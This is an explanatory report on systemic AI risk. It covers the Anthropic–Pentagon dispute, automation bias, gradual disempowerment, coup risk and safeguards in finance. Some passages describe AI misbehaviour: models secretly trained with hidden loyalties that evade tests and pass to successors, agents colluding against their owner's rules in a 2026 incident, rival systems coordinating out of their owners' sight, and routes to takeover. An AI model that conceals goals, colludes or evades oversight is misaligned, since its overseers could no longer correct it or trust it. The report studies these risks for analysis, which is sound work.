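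AI systems own nothing and have no legal authority. They would probably gain influence more from people no longer checking their answers than from refusing orders.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest test of a supplier's power against a user's is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on lethal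 autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that existing law does not address the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered to help the department switch suppliers if it found these limits unacceptable.

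Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces fight, not "unelected tech executives". The department also had a practical reason, since an officer planning an operation around a tool needs to know that it will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, wrote that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Officials said that Anthropic had suggested the department call it in real time to request exceptions, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

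On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might be open to sabotage. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods, to obtain Claude without the limits. These threats seem inconsistent, since one treats the product as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company.

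Anthropic had very little control over the copies of Claude that the department already had. It could not see what users asked, alter the model or shut it down, and the limits on military use existed only in the contract. The department and its cloud providers would have had to test any new version before it reached the department's systems. Anthropic's power lay in how it trained the model and in its freedom to refuse the contract.

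The department had made its two designations under different procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had no real basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Its ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), states that restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. In one known case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

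The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. In the judges' view, the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's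 'spectacular overreach'*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, but the court had not announced a decision by late November. For now the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, while other federal agencies may use Claude.

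So far the user, the Pentagon, has mostly won. It already held copies of the model, and Hegseth could tell Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. A bank could also have changed supplier, but it could not have told thousands of other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. A supplier might have much more power if it alone could make a model that the armed forces needed. In April, weeks after the designation, officials were already discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, its newer and more capable model. The September ruling still weakens suppliers. According to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026), Anthropic says the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

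### When approval becomes a formality

An institution can lose control of its decisions if the staff who approve the AI's proposals never reject any, even if it wins every dispute with its supplier.

People sometimes have too little time to overrule a system. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both airmen. British investigators found that training had taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

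A high volume of decisions has a similar effect, even without an emergency. Suppose an AI proposes 100 payments a day and gets one in 500 wrong, and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take nearly 17 hours a day and would find about one mistake a week. An employee who approved every payment without reading it would be right 99.8 per cent of the time and would finish long before a careful colleague.

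People also defer to automated advice when they have time to think. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. People might defer even more to a system that made fewer mistakes, since they would have more reason to trust it.

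Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found the same pattern among members of the public in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let them consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers controlled. People with the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than those without it when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the effect.

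If these figures held for an AI that is right nine times out of ten, people would gain about 21 points on average by using it. Deference is therefore often sensible, which makes it hard to train people out of it. But an approver who adopts the AI's mistakes is not an independent check on them. A little training could even increase overreliance. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in a national security setting. Those who knew a little about AI were more prone to trust it too much than those who knew almost nothing or a great deal.

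Skills can also fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to highlight growths in the bowel. In examinations performed without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28 per cent before its introduction to 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, and a change in the patients might explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, using an AI may weaken the skills staff need to take over when it fails.

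Danielsson and Uthemann argue that advice nobody can check differs little from a decision. Suppose that at 8pm on a Sunday a central bank's AI recommends lending £5 billion to one bank by midnight. It has analysed millions of contracts and predicts that the bank will otherwise fail and bring down three more. The committee cannot repeat the analysis in four hours. If its members reject the advice and the bank fails, they will take the blame, but if they follow it and lose the money, they can blame the model. This gives them a reason to follow the advice, so the AI in effect makes the decision even though the members vote.

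Their argument is less convincing when the AI gives reasons that people can verify. If it reports that the bank has £2 billion in cash and must pay out £6 billion on Monday morning, a phone call may be enough to check. A committee can also ask for a second opinion, or lend for one night instead of a month. But the formal grade of delegation is clearly a poor guide by itself, because it matters at least as much whether anyone could discover a mistake in time.

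To take a decision back, an institution needs people who know how to make it, data they can read, and enough time. The Anthropic dispute gives a rare indication of how much time. Several civilian agencies blocked Claude within days, but the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove it from its systems, and Hegseth planned to replace it with another supplier's product. Returning the work to people would probably take longer, because the department might first have to hire and train them.

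### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even without a sudden leap in AI or a hostile system.

1. Companies, governments and other large institutions serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
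2. People influence these institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot function without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, institutions will need people less, and both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where institutions already profit from things that harm people, AI will help them to do so more effectively.
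5. Losses in one area make losses elsewhere more likely, until people can no longer reverse them.

The dependence on human work is central to the argument, and taxation is a good example. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed, whatever its leaders think of them. If most of its revenue came from a few companies that ran data centres with hardly any staff, it would have more reason to please those companies. The companies could then spend some of their profits lobbying for laws that suit them, and citizens who were out of work would have little to bargain with, because a strike has no effect if nobody needs the strikers' work.

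The best reply is that people can keep control of institutions that do not need their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend large sums on them because they vote and the law protects what they own. Shareholders control companies in which they have never worked. If AI systems reliably do what their owners and elected governments ask, everyone could keep control in the same way. People could also use AI to read a budget, notice sooner that an institution was neglecting them, and organise a campaign.

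That reply seems strong for countries with fair elections and widely shared wealth. Norway's government could collect its vast oil and gas revenues with few workers, and the country has remained one of the world's most democratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and political scientists have long disagreed about whether oil helps dictators elsewhere ignore their citizens. Pensioners also live in states that still depend on their children's work. The reply is therefore much less reassuring for people who own little and cannot vote their government out.

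*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume, explicitly or not, that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That advance might be interrupted, because chip factories and power grids need skilled workers and a fairly orderly society. People who were losing their jobs could vote, strike or protest while institutions still needed them. The argument remains an untested conjecture because every government and large company still depends heavily on human work.

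### Hidden loyalties

Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which hardly anyone is in control, whereas Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few people could control far too much. Seizing a state has always required the cooperation of many people. In December 2024 the president of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, but many soldiers were slow to follow orders, and lawmakers voted the decree down within hours. If AI did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a leader could seize power with far fewer willing people.

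If a leader ordered government systems to obey nobody else, others would have a chance to notice and object. A hidden loyalty would be harder to resist. A senior employee at an AI company, or a spy who had broken into its network, could train a model to serve them secretly while it behaved normally in tests. If the army, the police and the central bank all adopted the model, each would believe that it controlled its own system, but the person who had planted the loyalty would control them all. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that AI systems could pass the loyalty on to successors they help to build.

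There is no known case of a model being secretly trained to help with a coup. The *Sleeper Agents* experiment showed that a planted behaviour can survive safety training, but that behaviour was a simple one triggered by a date in the prompt. Helping with a coup would be much harder, because the model would have to recognise the right moment, act in several institutions at once, and avoid detection beforehand.

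Finding such a loyalty would depend on how much access investigators had to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could question the model but could not see its training data or internal workings. Most institutions that rent a model have the same limited access.

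The Pentagon's case against Anthropic eventually relied on a milder version of this worry. In a court filing quoted by Law&Crime, Anthropic said that the government had stopped claiming the company had a veto over deployed models. Instead, the government feared that Anthropic would secretly build limits into a future model and that the department's tests might miss them. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company would do this. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which suggests that other companies' models carry a similar risk.

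The dispute also affects one possible protection against coups, which is to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. In principle this fits the clause the Pentagon wanted, because a coup is not a lawful use. But someone has to judge, often quickly, whether an order is lawful. Letting the model judge would give it a veto over its user, which the Pentagon will not accept. But if only the user judges, the model offers no protection against a user planning a coup.

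### Would rivals' systems act together?

The AI systems of two competing banks might cooperate against both banks, but this seems unlikely because they would need a shared aim, a way to communicate that neither bank was watching, and some assurance that neither would expose the other. Each bank also looks for unexplained losses and can retrain or replace a system that causes them. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could make such cooperation even less likely by using systems with different training, tasks and information.

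Cheating by several AI systems together can be much harder to hide when the systems have separate owners. Suppose each owner has a 30 per cent chance each month of noticing that its system is cheating. A single system would then have about a 12 per cent chance of going unnoticed for six months. If four systems with four owners cheated together, and each owner's chance of noticing was independent of the others', the chance that no owner noticed in six months would be about 1 in 5,000.

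These figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. If all four owners monitored their systems with the same AI model, they could all miss the same signs. Owners also have little reason to stop cooperation that benefits them, such as tacit collusion at their customers' expense. Copies of one model might also make the same harmful choice without communicating, because they reason in the same way. The argument from oversight is therefore good when applied to a secret alliance that harms the owners, but much weaker when applied to systems that act alike or cheat somebody else.

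The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 all belonged to OpenAI, so they did not have to overcome the barriers between rivals. The incident is evidence that agents can work together against their owner's rules, but not that they would do so across competing institutions. It slightly weakens the argument from oversight, because OpenAI had believed the agents were isolated.

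## Could this end in a global catastrophe?

Researchers define a global catastrophe in different ways. Turchin and Denkenberger count only human extinction or the end of civilisation. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses a broader definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which also covers a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Forecasters often prefer something they can count, such as the death of a tenth of humanity (now more than 800 million people) within five years. All these definitions require worldwide harm that people do not survive or cannot undo.

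A financial crisis, a long blackout or a limited war falls far short of a global catastrophe. The 2008 financial crisis cost millions of people their jobs, and fifteen years later Greece's economy was still smaller than before the crisis, but the world economy was growing again by 2010. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, some people in Puerto Rico waited nearly eleven months for electricity, and researchers attribute about 3,000 deaths to the storm and its aftermath. In 1999 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought in the mountains of Kashmir for less than three months. To become a global catastrophe, such an event would have to spread much further or destroy the things people need to recover.

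### Five conditions

The arrangement in the invented story could cause a global catastrophe only if five things were true:

1. Institutions let AI make decisions with very large consequences, either formally or because nobody really checks its advice.
2. Those AI systems affect one another across sectors.
3. A shared fault, or a conflict between the systems' goals, makes many of them act harmfully.
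4. People fail to stop them in time.
5. People cannot repair the damage.

| Condition | Observed | Simulated or tested | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential delegation | Software bids in power markets and fires some weapons without approval for each action | A language model managed a bank's payments in small scenarios | AI changes a central bank's collateral rules or raises a military alert by itself |
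| Links across sectors | Collateral demands, voltage dips and security alarms have spread trouble, without AI | Failures spread between networks in mathematical models | AI in one sector sets off AI in another |
| Shared fault or conflict | Many institutions share suppliers, and one bad update crashed millions of computers | Models share wrong answers in exams and escalate in war games | One fault misleads banks, grids and armies together |
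| Failure to interrupt | People stopped some false alarms and missed other errors | People often accept wrong advice from AI | People fail in several sectors at the same time |
| Irreparable damage | None | Climate models predict famine after a nuclear war | A cascade between AI systems leads to such a war, or to a collapse that lasts |

There is some evidence for each of the first four conditions, but it comes from separate episodes. Nobody has observed even two of these conditions together in AI systems that span several sectors.

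Irreparable damage is the hardest condition to meet, and nuclear war is the clearest way to meet it. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. They expected most of these people to starve because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Scientists disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to do this.

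A blackout is easier to repair than it looks because most of the equipment switches itself off before it breaks, which is why Italy had its power back within a day in 2003. If an attack or a badly wrong command destroyed hundreds of large transformers, recovery would take far longer, since a manufacturer can need two years or more to deliver one. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that food production, transport and power generation increasingly cannot run without computers, and that nuclear plants and dams become dangerous without maintenance. Even so, they think malicious software would have to disable many kinds of system at once to cause extinction, so links across sectors are central to the argument.

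### Why the odds are hard to calculate

One could guess a probability for each condition and multiply the guesses. If each condition had a 50 per cent chance and none affected the others, the chance of all five would be 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. The figures in this passage are illustrations, not estimates.

In reality the conditions share causes. Competition pushes companies and armies to delegate more, and it also pushes them to act faster, which leaves people less time to interrupt. Staff who have forgotten how to do a job are worse at overruling the AI and worse at rebuilding afterwards. Suppose there is an even chance that the world enters a reckless race, in which each condition has an 80 per cent chance, or a cautious period, in which each has a 20 per cent chance. Within each of these futures, the conditions are independent. Each one still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the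 chance of all five is now

0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.16

This is more than five times the first answer. If the five conditions always occurred together, the chance would be 50 per cent. But an early failure could also make the later conditions less likely, because, as Bales notes, dramatic accidents might lead governments to regulate AI more carefully. If the conditions ruled one another out, the chance would be zero. So if we know only that each condition has a 50 per cent chance, the combined chance could be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent.

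To do better, a forecaster would have to estimate the chance of delegation, then the chance of links given that delegation, then the chance of a shared fault or conflict given both, and so on. The later estimates would concern a world that nobody has seen. Multiplying the estimates also magnifies ordinary disagreements. Even if the five conditions were independent, a sceptic who gave each a 20 per cent chance would get 0.03 per cent overall, while a pessimist who gave each 80 per cent would get 33 per cent, about a thousand times as much.

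The risk also accumulates over time, because delegation and the links between systems can last for decades while faults keep occurring. If one dangerous fault arose each year and people had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one got through in twenty years would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Even if this chain of events is unlikely, the overall chance of a catastrophe from AI could be larger. For example, a false alarm in a single military warning system could start a war without involving a bank or a power grid.

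### A class of risks from many agents

Turchin and Denkenberger treat catastrophes caused by many interacting agents as a separate class because they can happen even when no agent is defective. In an arms race, for example, each country arms itself as a sensible response to the others, and all of them end up in more danger. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that regulating any one participant cannot prevent this, so the measures have to apply to society as a whole.

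They describe two main ways such interactions could do lasting harm. Advanced AI systems could fight a war that affected the whole surface of the Earth, much as a nuclear war would harm countries that took no part in it. Or an automated economy could run without people and gradually push them out.

The war between AI systems mostly involves AI far more capable than anything in the invented story. Turchin and Denkenberger assume that about a hundred teams will create human-level AI within two years of one another. If the teams finished at even intervals, they would be about seven days apart, so several systems might start improving themselves at almost the same time and then compete for power. Their gradual route needs much less capable AI, and they place it before any system can improve itself.

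### The production web

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, classify AI risks in *TASRA* (2023) by who is responsible for them. Their first type, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm from technology that no single institution is mainly responsible for creating. In the other types, the technology has an identifiable creator, who may have underestimated its reach, misjudged its effects, ignored the harm it did or meant to do harm. Critch and Russell cite the 2010 flash crash as a real case of diffused responsibility. People reversed much of the damage afterwards, but they doubt that this will always be possible.

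The "production web" is a fictional case that Critch first described in 2021. Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and it soon does nearly all the managers' work. Another version can write software and improves the first. Companies that automate fully operate faster and at lower cost, and their competitors copy them or close. Life gets better in almost every country at first, and many people who lose their jobs receive enough money to retire.

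Automated companies then begin to prefer trading with one another. Suppose an automated builder asks two steelmakers for a price. One replies in three seconds, while the other needs three days because its staff must approve the deal. The builder buys from the faster one, even if the steel is identical. Eventually, automated mining, construction, power, transport and manufacturing companies can supply one another with everything they need.

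The companies' goals are a mixture of profit, size and status that the software learned by imitating human executives. Since the loop no longer needs people as workers or customers, nothing in those goals protects people. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time everyone agrees this is happening, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot simply turn them off. In the best ending, governments organise a shutdown that causes decades of hardship and perhaps famine, and in the worst, humanity dies out.

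The production web has the same delegation and links as the eleven-minute story, but it develops over years and needs no sudden fault. People therefore have far more chances to intervene, and the story depends heavily on them failing to agree when to stop. Critch and Russell compare the companies to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or regulate. The comparison makes a long delay believable, but it is a weaker reason to expect that every government would still be waiting when the drinking water ran out.

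### Polycrisis and accumulative risk

Bales develops a model in which several kinds of harm from AI combine into a "polycrisis". It makes three claims:

- HARMS: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment.
- INTERACTION: together they will do much more harm than the sum of what each would do alone.
- CATASTROPHE: the total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

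He also makes assumptions that exclude the most familiar AI disasters, at least at the start. In his scenario, many people and institutions hold power, and nobody dominates the world. Change is fast, but people can still keep up by using AI tools and more agile institutions. AI agents are common, but none pursues a goal without limit. AI quickly becomes more capable and spreads through the economy, the armed forces and research. He does not argue for these assumptions, so his conclusion depends on them.

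The case for a global catastrophe depends mostly on how problems interact. Suppose a power company has 200 repair crews. A storm would keep 150 of them busy, and a cyberattack on its substations would need 120. The company could handle either one straight away, but if both happened together it would be 70 crews short, and some customers would stay without power even though neither event was unusually bad. Bales argues that AI could similarly wear down a whole society's ability to respond to crises. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid exhausted British hospitals. Inequality could cause unrest and protect the rich from problems that only they had the power to fix, and disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problems were.

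The accidents on Bales's list include AI failures in complex, interconnected systems, so the cascade in the invented story would be one contributor to a polycrisis. The cascade's main effect might be to use up money, trust and attention just before something worse happened.

Bales offers three speculative pathways to catastrophe. First, a few people, companies or states could gain extreme power and use it to stay in control. Second, competition could lead everyone to hand decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests or optimize for crude targets such as economic output, until nobody could take control back. This resembles gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over institutions. Third, an AI takeover that would fail today might succeed in a weakened society that had already given AI much power.

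Bales says that he focuses on how things could go wrong and leaves out most of the benefits. For instance, AI might help defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers, and it could help governments deal with several emergencies at once. His argument gives good reason to study the danger, which is all he claims, but it does not show that a polycrisis is likely.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh reaches a similar conclusion about "accumulative" catastrophes through a different argument. She treats society as a set of connected systems and imagines how harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption might build up by 2040. Each harm weakens society a little, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Bales regards the two accounts as complementary because Kasirzadeh's theory is more abstract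 and the future she imagines is more specific.

In these accounts, a fast cascade matters less than the invented story might suggest. Unless it started a major war, it would probably lead to a global catastrophe only if it struck a society that was already badly weakened, or left one unable to cope with the next shock.

### Would society recover?

Societies have recovered from crises far worse than a few days without markets or electricity. By the mid-1950s, West Germany and Japan were producing more than before the Second World War. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, but Europe's states and churches survived.

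West Germany and Japan, however, had help from the United States, whose factories and farms were intact. If every large economy failed together, none could give the others that kind of help. Collapses of connected societies have also lasted a long time. Around 1200 BC, several trading states around the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few decades, and the Greeks lost the use of writing for about four centuries. Historians still argue about the causes, and modern societies know far more about how to rebuild.

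Past recoveries are a convincing reason to doubt that a market crash or a blackout would become a global catastrophe. They are much less reassuring about a large nuclear war, which has never happened, or a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power. Even if factories and cities recovered completely, people might still be unable to remove such a government.

### Will institutions adopt AI slowly enough?

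In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread only as fast as people, organisations and laws can change. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. Failures like this make institutions cautious, and strict regulation slows adoption further.

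Finance mostly fits their argument, since firms and central banks still leave few decisions entirely to AI. Armed forces fit it less well, as NATO's quick purchase of Maven showed. Fear that an enemy will act faster can outweigh caution, and staff can come to depend on AI even when its official role is only to advise.

Probably the best reason to think the full scenario unlikely in the next few years is Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that slow adoption gives institutions time to learn from small failures. But if institutions respond to each success by delegating a little more, and never test what would happen if several systems failed together, slow adoption only delays the danger.

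### Do rival owners make the system safer?

Banks compete with each other, and countries do not want to depend on their enemies' technology, so rivals have reasons to build different systems and to look for weaknesses in each other's. China's army, for example, is very unlikely to run its warning system on an American model. Using different systems greatly reduces the chance that one fault would mislead every army at once.

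Having different owners run the AI systems is good protection against a shared flaw making them all fail worldwide, though models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. It is not good protection against a cascade, in which one system's failure triggers others, or against a war, because the rivalry between hostile armies is itself the danger.

Concentration might even make a disaster easier to stop, because fewer pairs of organisations might need to reach an agreement. Four organisations have six such pairs, while 400 have 79,800. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to failing in 1998, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the heads of large banks, and fourteen firms put in about $3.6 billion within days. It would have been much harder to arrange that with thousands of small lenders.

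It worked because the banks all stood to lose if the fund collapsed. Hostile armies may have no such shared interest, although the United States and the Soviet Union did set up a direct line for crises in 1963. When there are few actors, each one's mistakes also affect more people. Bales sees the concentration of power as central to how a lasting catastrophe could come about. Four controllers might avoid an accidental cascade more easily than 400 would, but it might be harder to remove one that abused its power.

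### Official and expert judgements in 2026

In the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability, 87 per cent of the contacts surveyed named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, up from 50 per cent in May. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system in latest Fed survey*, reports that they were thinking of cyberattacks, complicated ways of financing AI, and a slowdown in AI companies' earnings that could bring down share prices. These are different dangers from the concentration of decision-making among a few AI systems.

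Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports 23 respondents, so the 87 per cent were 20 people. The New York Fed's staff collect these views as part of their "market intelligence gathering", according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, and the survey normally covers only the next 12 to 18 months. The survey is a useful sign of what people in finance worry about, but not a poll of experts on global catastrophe.

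Much of the worry concerns AI as an investment. Mint reports that the largest American banking groups had nearly $1 trillion at stake in big technology firms, data-centre developers, related financing vehicles and utilities. If AI companies disappointed investors, banks and power companies could suffer together, even without any AI system making a decision. The ECB warned in the same month that AI companies' share prices depended on very ambitious earnings expectations.

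Two official warnings come closer to the scenario, though both were about finance. According to Mint, the Fed's report also warned of herding among firms that trade with similar models. In his speech on 16 November, Michael Barr mentioned the possibility of "rogue AI agents" exploiting weaknesses in the financial system, CNA reports. Habertürk's *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* (2026) adds that the Fed's report judged cyberattacks and unsustainable public debt to have the most severe potential effects.

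There appears to be no published probability for the whole scenario. Turchin and Denkenberger left the relative likelihood of their several dozen risks to later work, and Bales argues only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve more study. The closest available estimates cover AI disasters of every kind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was about 2 per cent among superforecasters, who have an unusually good forecasting record, and 12 per cent among specialists in AI risk.

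Those figures also cover takeovers, engineered diseases and other routes, so anyone who accepts one of them should give this scenario a lower probability of killing that many people. The figures don't limit the chance of a lasting dictatorship that killed fewer people. They also predate today's AI agents, and months of discussion during the tournament did little to bring the two groups closer to agreement.

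## Which safeguards exist, and would they work?

Most safeguards with legal force are in finance, where regulators can inspect some large technology suppliers and exchanges must stop trading when prices fall too far. The guidance specific to AI agents is voluntary. The United States and China have made unenforceable promises about AI and nuclear weapons. No safeguard seems designed to stop a failure from spreading between banks, power grids and armed forces.

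| Safeguard | Acts against | Does it bind? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British oversight of critical third parties | Dependence on few suppliers | Yes, for services to finance | Three British financial regulators |
| EU oversight of technology suppliers to finance | Dependence on few suppliers | Partly | EU and national financial regulators |
| Financial Stability Board's practices for AI | Excessive delegation | No | Nobody, unless national regulators adopt them |
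| Trading halts | Cascades | Yes | Exchanges and market regulators |
| Market-wide kill switch for AI trading | Cascades | Only an idea so far | Nobody |
| Stress tests for AI | Cascades | No, only early trials | Nobody |
| US-China statement on nuclear weapons | Military escalation | No | Nobody |
| US-China channel for AI incidents | Military escalation | No | Nobody |

### Oversight of the main suppliers

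Since 13 July 2026, British regulators have directly overseen four cloud companies that serve banks and insurers. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names them as the local subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury designated them critical third parties under financial services law, so they can't opt out. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can demand information from them, assess how well they would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules for them. According to Tech Monitor, the companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents.

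The regime is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents failures. It came into force on 1 January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that a cloud outage hit numerous financial firms that October. No cloud company was under the regulators' oversight at the time, because the first designations came later (HSF Kramer, *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*).

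The oversight is also mainly a defence against outages. A cloud service can run perfectly while the model on it produces the same bad advice for every bank. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. The oversight covers only services to the financial sector, so British regulators would not examine what Google supplies to a grid operator or an army. They also could not have stopped the cut-off of June 2026, because the American government ordered it. The regulators could restrict a supplier's business with financial firms if it persistently broke the rules, but banning a cloud service that most banks use would cause the disruption they want to avoid.

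The EU began earlier than the UK and chose more companies. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and regulators designated 19 suppliers as critical in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon, Google Named by EU Among ‘Critical’ Tech Providers for Finance Industry* (2025). Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system* still put the number at 19 after the British announcement. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* explains that the regulators started from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. This method is sensible because it can reveal a supplier that no single bank considers especially important.

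The European list includes Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group, which sell market data, so it covers some of the shared inputs that could mislead many different models at once. But the regulators examine a company's governance, risk management and resilience without checking whether each report it sends out is true, so the false pipeline report in the invented story could still get through.

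Suppliers do not have to follow the EU overseers' recommendations, but national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks stop using suppliers that don't. A supplier that withholds information faces a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a supplier with a yearly turnover of $365 billion, that is up to $10 million a day, or about $1.8 billion over six months.

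### Fallback models and second suppliers

DORA requires financial firms to have an exit plan for outside technology that supports their critical functions. It doesn't specifically require a second AI model. The June draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) suggests that firms arrange either another AI supplier or a way to do the work manually, but these practices are voluntary.

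A second supplier is good protection if the first has a fire in its data centre, and much weaker protection against wrong answers. Suppose a bank uses one company's model to check another's, and each model is wrong in a share p of decisions. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models from different companies are each wrong 2 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong once in 2,500 decisions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong about once in 160. Correlation here is the chance that both are wrong minus p², divided by p(1 − p), where p is each model's error rate. Models from different companies already share many mistakes, and a bank will usually give both models the same customer file or news report. The two companies may also use the same cloud provider or answer to the same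 government.

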